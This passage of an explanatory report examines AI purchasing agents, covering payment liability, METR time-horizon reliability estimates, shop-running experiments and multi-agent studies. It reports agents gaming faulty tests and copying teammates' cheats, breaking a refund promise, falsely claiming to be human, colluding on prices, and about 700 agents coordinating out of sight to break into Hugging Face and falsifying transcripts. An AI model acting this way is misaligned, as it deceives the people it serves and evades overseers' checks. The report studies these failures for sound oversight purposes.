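The seller knows it has been paid but may know nothing about the buyer. Proof of payment is probably enough for a data sheet costing a few cents. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 under limits approved in advance, so a seller can also have evidence of consent.

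| Design | Who vouches | What the seller can verify | Who bears the loss from a wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The issuer of the buyer's credential, or the agent's vendor | The buyer's limits and the agent's choice | Left to the payment network |
| OpenAI and Stripe | The AI platform and Stripe | A token valid for this payment | Left to ordinary card disputes |
| Visa | Visa | An approved agent's signature and token | The cardholder |
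| Mastercard | Mastercard | An approved agent's signature and token | Not specified |
| American Express | American Express | A payment credential issued only to verified agents | American Express, for covered errors, once its protection starts |
| x402 | Nobody | A valid payment | The buyer, unless the seller gives a refund |

### Who pays for the wrong bolts

With a Visa card, the manufacturer would probably pay. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells web agents, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules require the cardholder to define payment instructions and require records of the order to be kept for 120 days, but they don't require a record of how the agent interpreted those instructions. Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have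 no category for agents' mistakes.

TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* repeats a similar example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent follows every instruction, booking a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. But the ticket is useless because the one-hour connection is too short for the traveller to clear customs and check in their bags again.

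Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records who authorized an agent to shop and what it could buy. Sataua (2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*) asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase. The company pointed to this record but didn't say who would pay.

American Express has made the most generous promise. In *The next generation of commerce*, the company says it will cover eligible US credit-card customers when a registered agent's purchase differs from the intent the customer confirmed. The customer must first try to return the goods, and a claim may fail if the intent was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". The manufacturer might have a good claim if the manager had confirmed "class 8.8", but probably not if she had confirmed only "steel bolts", because that is what the agent bought.

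At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This proposal has the same difficulty, because the agent that bought the wrong bolts stayed within its written instructions. The article adds that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, though US consumer-protection rules mostly don't cover a company buying parts.

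### What agents bought in 2026

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and withdrew it about five months later. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* attributes the decision to poor performance. The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that checkout was "transitioning to apps, where purchases can occur more seamlessly". Users had researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there, and Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools of this kind, according to TechRound.

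The protocol behind Instant Checkout continued after Instant Checkout ended. In March, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) expected the protocol to support purchases through retailers' own ChatGPT apps. But Forrester found that most merchants with such apps seem to send customers to their own websites to pay.

The card companies went ahead, mostly on a small scale. In March, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated banking framework (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*). In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption of agent purchases as "relatively limited". American Express released the first parts of its developer kit that month, but was still developing the part for registering agents, on which its promised protection depends.

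On 2 July, Visa (2026) announced live purchases by agents at independent European merchants. According to TinyFish, more than 30 card issuers but only four merchants took part. These purchases show that the system works outside a test shop, but they don't show that many people want to use it.

Mastercard went further on 17 September, introducing a virtual card that lets an agent buy things without asking before each purchase, although cardholders can set spending limits, restrict the choice of shops or require approval. Sataua reports a survey, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. ACI's product director told Sataua that shoppers want to make the final click themselves. This may be less true of purchasing managers who reorder the same parts every month.

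## How well do current agents hold long-running roles?

A purchasing manager who lets an agent reorder parts for three months without asking for approval is trusting it to keep buying the right ones. Researchers have mostly measured whether an agent can finish a single well-described task. The evidence on longer roles comes from simulated businesses, a real office shop and AI companies' records of how people use their agents.

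### How METR measures task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares agents with people by the length of the tasks they can do. Its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

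1. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to try the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
2. The agent tries each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the work, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success to the time people needed, then finds where success falls to 50% or 80%.

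The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because each step in a long task has to depend on what happened before, as when each bug fix in a program reveals another bug.

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent can complete half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes that December. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish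 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The long-run trend was a doubling every six or seven months.

### How precise the estimates are

The figure for any one model is rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) released in January take people eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks.

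Small choices in the analysis also matter more when hard tasks are scarce. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence that agents are improving fast than that a particular model can do a week's work.

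For the purchasing manager, the choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. METR's main suite consists of software and research problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. People do these tasks without background knowledge, so an eight-hour task is closer to a new contractor's day than to an experienced employee's. In January, METR (2026) noted that the suite had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, although most human projects that last months require collaboration. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter when models used a computer by looking at the screen, partly because they had poor vision. That comparison used older models, but a supplier with only an ordinary website may require this kind of work.

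The November update includes some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Longer projects raise similar problems. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success to pursue. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely to fully automate AI research.

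### If the chance of failure were constant

A 50% success rate is no use for paying invoices, so the manager needs to know how much shorter a task must be before the agent becomes reliable. Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through a task of length *h*, it has a 25% chance of getting through one twice as long, because it must survive two such stretches in a row. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is:

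```
S(t) = 2^(-t/h)
```

Rearranging gives the longest task the agent can do at any required success rate *S*:

```
t = h × log2(1/S)
```

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a work week, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task | With a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | *h* | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32*h* | 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15*h* | 6 hours |
| 99% | 0.014*h* | 35 minutes |

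Suppose the purchasing job would take a person two hours on each of the 64 weekdays in the 90 days, or 128 hours in all. If it were one continuous task, the agent's chance of completing it would be 2^(−128/40), or 11%.

But most of the job consists of short, separate tasks, and a mistake in one doesn't have to affect the next. If the agent handles 60 routine orders and payments and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has a 55% chance of getting them all right. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 94%. A person would make mistakes too, so the manager also has to consider how much harm each mistake would do and how soon somebody would notice it.

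### Where agents depart from the model

METR's published horizons don't follow the constant-rate formula closely. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February, before the correction:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
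| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

In each case, the tasks that agents complete reliably are shorter than the formula predicts. However, the last column isn't an independent measurement. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon even if the agent does no worse on easy ones.

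A likely reason for the gap is that failure depends more on the task than on chance errors at any given minute. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second try would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% success rate on the mixed group, the rate would rise only to about 58%.

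Ten correct steel orders would be good evidence that the purchasing agent can place an eleventh of the same kind. They would be much weaker evidence that it can order galvanized tube, or deal with a supplier that quotes by the metre instead of the tonne. If it can't read an engineering drawing, it may order the wrong bolts every time.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

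METR's task suite cannot reliably measure whether an agent meets a 99% reliability standard. METR estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to fall short of 99%.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on real work that its researchers gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, estimates how often agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

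| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row take about twice as long as those in the first. If agents failed at a constant rate over time, the second row's success rates would be the square of the first row's, or 5% for March and 21% for October. Agents did better than that on the longer tasks, perhaps because researchers hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. OpenAI warns that the tasks researchers assign may have changed between March and October, so the improvement may not come entirely from better agents.

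The type of work mattered more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying "humans are still central to AI development". Watching for late deliveries resembles the monitoring work, so the 79% figure is mildly encouraging for the delivery checker.

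Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show how far METR's benchmark overstates agents' usefulness. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as those Google found. Another of his comparisons, for the best models on 1 September, implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

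Naam's ratios are less certain than they look, because he estimated those horizons from the models' scores on a separate index of capabilities, and METR didn't measure them. Some real assignments may also have been impossible for anyone to complete, an objection he discusses. Even so, a large gap is plausible. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did.

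### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The freelancers spent a mean of about 29 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human reviewers then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

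In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still falls short of the human standard on more than half of the projects.

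These projects are more varied than METR's and include work that only a person can judge. But each has a fixed brief and a single deliverable, so the agent doesn't have to deal with a client who changes the brief halfway through, or remember what it promised months earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result comes from a single employer, but a firm deciding whether to give an agent a job would apply the same test. The result is also consistent with Fable 5.2's score on the index, since an employee whose work was acceptable only 41% of the time would soon lose the job.

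### Running a shop

Running a shop is closer to the purchasing agent's job, because today's stock depends on last week's orders. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, February 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to email suppliers, set prices and restock the machine, none of which is hard by itself.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for one human who played once. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that collapsed, often because the agent thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, or forgot an order. In one run, the agent decided to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and when the model's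 context window filled up, so more room for old messages probably wouldn't have prevented them.

Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, that November. It lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so these agents avoided collapse but were still far from running the business well. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

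A higher balance didn't always mean better conduct. Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximize its money, promised one customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. A bicycle-rack maker that judged its agent only by the price of steel might first learn of such behavior from a supplier's complaint.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, under the name Claudius. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius. The agent found unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, bought tungsten cubes and sold them below cost, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Around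 1 April, it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer and said it would deliver orders by hand.

The second phase, which Anthropic described that December, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Better models helped, and so did ordinary business tools. Claudius got a customer database, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acting as chief executive helped much less, since it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

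Employees could still talk Claudius into bad ideas. It was ready to agree to a contract for future delivery of onions until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The employees were trying to trick it, so these incidents don't show how often an agent would make these mistakes with ordinary customers. But suppliers also have reasons to test what a purchasing agent will accept.

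Project Vend is the best evidence here on holding a role, because the customers, money and deliveries were real and the work lasted months. It was one business, though, and its developers kept changing the model and its tools as they found problems. The results show that a supervised agent can improve at a job, but not how likely an agent left alone would be to still be doing well after 90 days.

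### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A long role includes many simple steps, such as reading a quantity from a form. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models get easy things right every time. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when the test required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

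The questions target known weaknesses, so an agent wouldn't necessarily misread 14% of its invoices. The gap between the two scores is more informative because it suggests that a manager who watched the agent handle one invoice correctly could easily overestimate how well it would handle the next fifty, in slightly different layouts.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The purchasing agent would therefore do better to order through a supplier's MCP server, which returns the price as text, than to order from a web page and read the price from a picture of it. Software can also check that the order quantity matches what the manager approved, without relying on the model to notice a difference.

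### How long people leave agents alone

What people let agents do is separate from what agents can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn, measured from a user's request to when the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so it probably came partly from users giving the agent more ambitious work.

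New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. This kind of oversight is difficult for the purchasing manager, who has other work to do and can't always be watching.

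Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September 2026 that, in OpenAI's records, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one intervention.

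Almost all these data come from coding, where a user can run tests and restore an earlier version if the agent breaks something. The manufacturer can't undo a steel order once the supplier has cut the tube. Short turns may also reflect habit or small requests, so they don't show how long an agent could safely work alone.

### What the manager could hand over

The evidence supports giving the purchasing agent a substantial part of the job, with supervision that varies by task:

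| Part of the job | Reasonable supervision |
|---|---|
| Comparing prices and tracking deliveries | Let the agent work alone, and check a sample each week |
| Reordering the same parts from known suppliers | Let it order within fixed limits on price, quantity and stock, with software enforcing them |
| Paying invoices | Have software match each invoice to an order and a delivery, and send any mismatch to a person |
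| Choosing a new supplier or a substitute material | Have the agent prepare the options and the manager decide |
| Revising the purchasing plan when demand changes | Have the manager decide, using the agent's analysis |

The first two rows fit what current agents do best, which is frequent work with checkable results. The last two need the kind of judgment that agents did poorly on in METR's tests. Paying invoices is simple, but a mistake is expensive, so the firm shouldn't rely on the model's accuracy alone. The manager could also review every order for the first few weeks, then relax the checks separately for each type of order, since success with steel tube is little evidence of success with anything unfamiliar.

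A person still has to check the stock and the spending every week, rather than hand over the role for 90 days and return at the end, because an agent that has misunderstood a delivery may keep acting on the mistake. Having a second agent do the checking would help only if it noticed mistakes the first one missed. In Project Vend, the agent acting as chief executive was too lenient to be much of a check.

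Reliability over months is hard to measure directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of 90-day jobs fail, a tester would need to run 59 independent jobs without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Each job would take three months unless the tester simulated the suppliers and customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the model being tested could be out of date before the first job ended.

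The vendor whose agent works for four hundred firms can collect this evidence more easily. It could record how many firms' agents were still buying the right materials after 90 days, how often a manager had to step in, and what the mistakes cost. A failure that affected one firm in fifty would appear about eight times in the vendor's records, but the bicycle-rack maker might never see it in its own trial.

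## Do identified agents behave well in groups?

The vendor could learn from its records that each of its four hundred customers' agents does its own job well, and still learn little about how agents act together. The purchasing agent shares records with its delivery checker, competes with other buyers for steel and bargains with suppliers' agents. Identity systems can establish whose agents these are, but knowing this is a reason to trust the agents only if identified agents behave better in groups.

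Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's industry department and dated 10 August, sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share:

| Setting | What trust rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One firm runs every agent | Direct knowledge of where each agent came from | The purchasing agent and its delivery checker |
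| Several firms accept common rules | The agreement and whoever enforces it | A trading platform that steel suppliers and their customers have joined |
| No common authority | Whatever a firm can verify, and otherwise only how the agent behaves | The bolt supplier found on day 50 |

They class identity and logging as foundational controls, which other controls depend on. For example, the manufacturer can't withdraw a misbehaving agent's permission until it knows which agent misbehaved. But if identity were enough to produce good behaviour, groups of agents inside one firm should cause little trouble.

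### Cheating that spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (an agent is counted once for each round it played). Most used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

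When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of each member's latest code. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. A later experiment traced this to one sentence telling agents how acceptance worked. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

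Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked well only before a cheat had been accepted. When warned about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning was about an accepted cheat.

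Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the 70% rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but everyone followed the rule on the next problem.

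Identifying the agents better would not have helped, because every agent already belonged to the team. When Vaid showed a working cheat to agents outside a team, naming an accepted teammate as its source didn't change how many cheated. The log was part of the problem, because the cheat spread through the shared file. At the bicycle-rack maker, a delivery checker might mark loads as complete without comparing weights, and other agents that read its accepted entries might start doing the same. The firm could keep a full log for investigators and show its agents much less of it. It could also accept an entry only after a check that the agents can't see, as Vaid recommends for code.

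Switching to a different model might help most. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### Problems that belong to nobody

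Agents in a team can also do harm by sticking to their own jobs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared how a single agent and a team using the same model settled the conflict.

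The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

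Much of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility in teams. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the advantage. They explained less on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

The obvious remedies were unreliable:

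| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | Didn't close the gap, even when reviewers looked for safety problems |
| Every coder is personally responsible for safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Group chat | Helped partly, with two of the models |
| Written safety requirements | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| One coder leads on safety and may change any file | Closed the gap for three of the five models |
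| Safety lead and written requirements together | Reliably closed the gap |

The combination also did best on the news task, though with Opus 4.6 it left a gap of 8 points. All the models were Claude models. In both software tasks, the agents couldn't meet both the safety goal and the business goal, which was low cost for the sepsis program and high readership for the news recommender.

Assigning responsibility helped here when one agent held it and had the power to act. The failures happened even though the project manager knew exactly which coder had written what, so identity didn't help. Logs helped Srinivasan and colleagues explain the failures afterwards but wouldn't have made any coder test the finished program. The bicycle-rack maker has the same kind of gap if one agent orders tube, another tracks deliveries and a third pays invoices. It could make one of them responsible for ensuring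 that the firm pays only for steel it needs and has received, and let that agent stop a payment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also belonged to a single company, OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, much like the agents in Vaid's experiments, and were looking for a way to get a passing score.

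A lack of identity or organization didn't cause the attack. OpenAI knew the agents were its own, and the agents used names for one another. One of them coordinated much of the work and gave out hundreds of assignments, so clear roles made the group better at pursuing the wrong goal. A safety lead might have objected, but only if it had itself resisted the group's aim. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks, which points to a fault in the models as well as in the isolation.

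Logs were essential to the investigation, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A firm therefore needs records that its agents can't alter and some way to read them. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### A separate agent for each user

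When agents work for different people, they may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) tested five models on 77 scenarios in which several users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. In each scenario, it compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user. The teams did worse in all four settings, and in two they failed completely when the agents couldn't exchange messages.

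For group orders and bookings, the researchers followed one user's request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met it about twice as often as the teams did. When a team placed an order, somebody had sent the request to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of cases, but the message had reached that agent's working context by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Agents also made changes that went against the user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, agents made unsupported claims about a person, as judged by Opus 5 itself. The study doesn't establish that either behaviour caused the poor results.

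The researchers then reran orders that had failed, with various changes. The table shows how often the rerun met the request:

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read its messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

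A lead agent made no real difference here, presumably because a lead that hasn't read the messages is no better informed than anyone else. A lead did help in some of the other settings, so a firm can't assume that a remedy for one kind of job will work for another. Knowing each agent's user didn't help, and a log would have shown only that the message had arrived. A rule in the ordering system did work. In a federation, the platform's operator can impose such a rule on every member, but a manufacturer dealing with a supplier on the open web can apply it only to its own agent. A single coordinator might do better still, but competing steel buyers are unlikely to let one agent act for all of them.

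One experiment found that agents can work together better when each has a different number, even if the number isn't a verified identity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide eight jobs among shared resources. Groups using GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 6 jobs when agents had no private number, 5.1 when all nine had the same number, and 7.25 when each had a different one. Identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same time, and different numbers seem to help them choose differently. The numbers made no difference with a Claude Haiku model.

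### Markets with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents answered them. In the larger version, 100 customers could choose among 300 businesses. A purchase counted as useful only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the researchers measured its value minus the price paid.

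When the customers' agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the total benefit to customers by 65% for agents using Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% for those using GPT-4o.

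A steel supplier with a verified identity can still win an order at a poor price by replying first. Ordinary software could fix this without better models, by preventing the manufacturer's agent from accepting any offer until three suppliers have replied. Verified credentials would help with another problem in the study, where businesses invented awards and certificates. These inventions barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but several weaker models sent more money to the dishonest businesses. Verifying identity would help even more against the fraud in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where one agent poses as many sellers, provided the check identifies the person or firm behind them.

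A newer experiment used real goods and people who knew one another. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings without further approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

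People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Everyone knew who owned each agent, and the people with weaker agents lost money without anyone having to behave badly. Someone reading a log of the negotiations would notice the loss only if they knew what a better agent could have got, which Anthropic learned by running the same market four times. The purchasing manager could get some of that information by asking for a few quotes herself.

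Sellers' agents can also keep prices high without an agreement. A pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) simulated five markets, each with two firms run by GPT-6 Luna. Collusion formed in three. When both agents stayed, the high prices lasted through all 30 remaining periods. When the researchers replaced both agents, prices stayed in the collusive range for only 1 of 30 periods, but mainly because the new agents began by charging even more. Identifying both firms wouldn't prevent this kind of collusion, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that it can't be detected from one firm's records. A regulator or platform would need both firms' records.

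Agents that don't know each other may benefit more from a neutral intermediary than from seeing each other's history. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents bartered over 200 rounds. An agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing, but every agent could see how its partners had behaved before. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including public reputation scores and contracts with penalties. The market held up best when agents could ask a neutral party to carry out the exchange, and the strongest attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3% without making the market collapse. The agents all used the same model and had instructions to look after only themselves. With the bolt supplier found on day 50, the manufacturer could similarly use an escrow service that holds its payment until the bolts arrive,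 although somebody would still have to check their grade.
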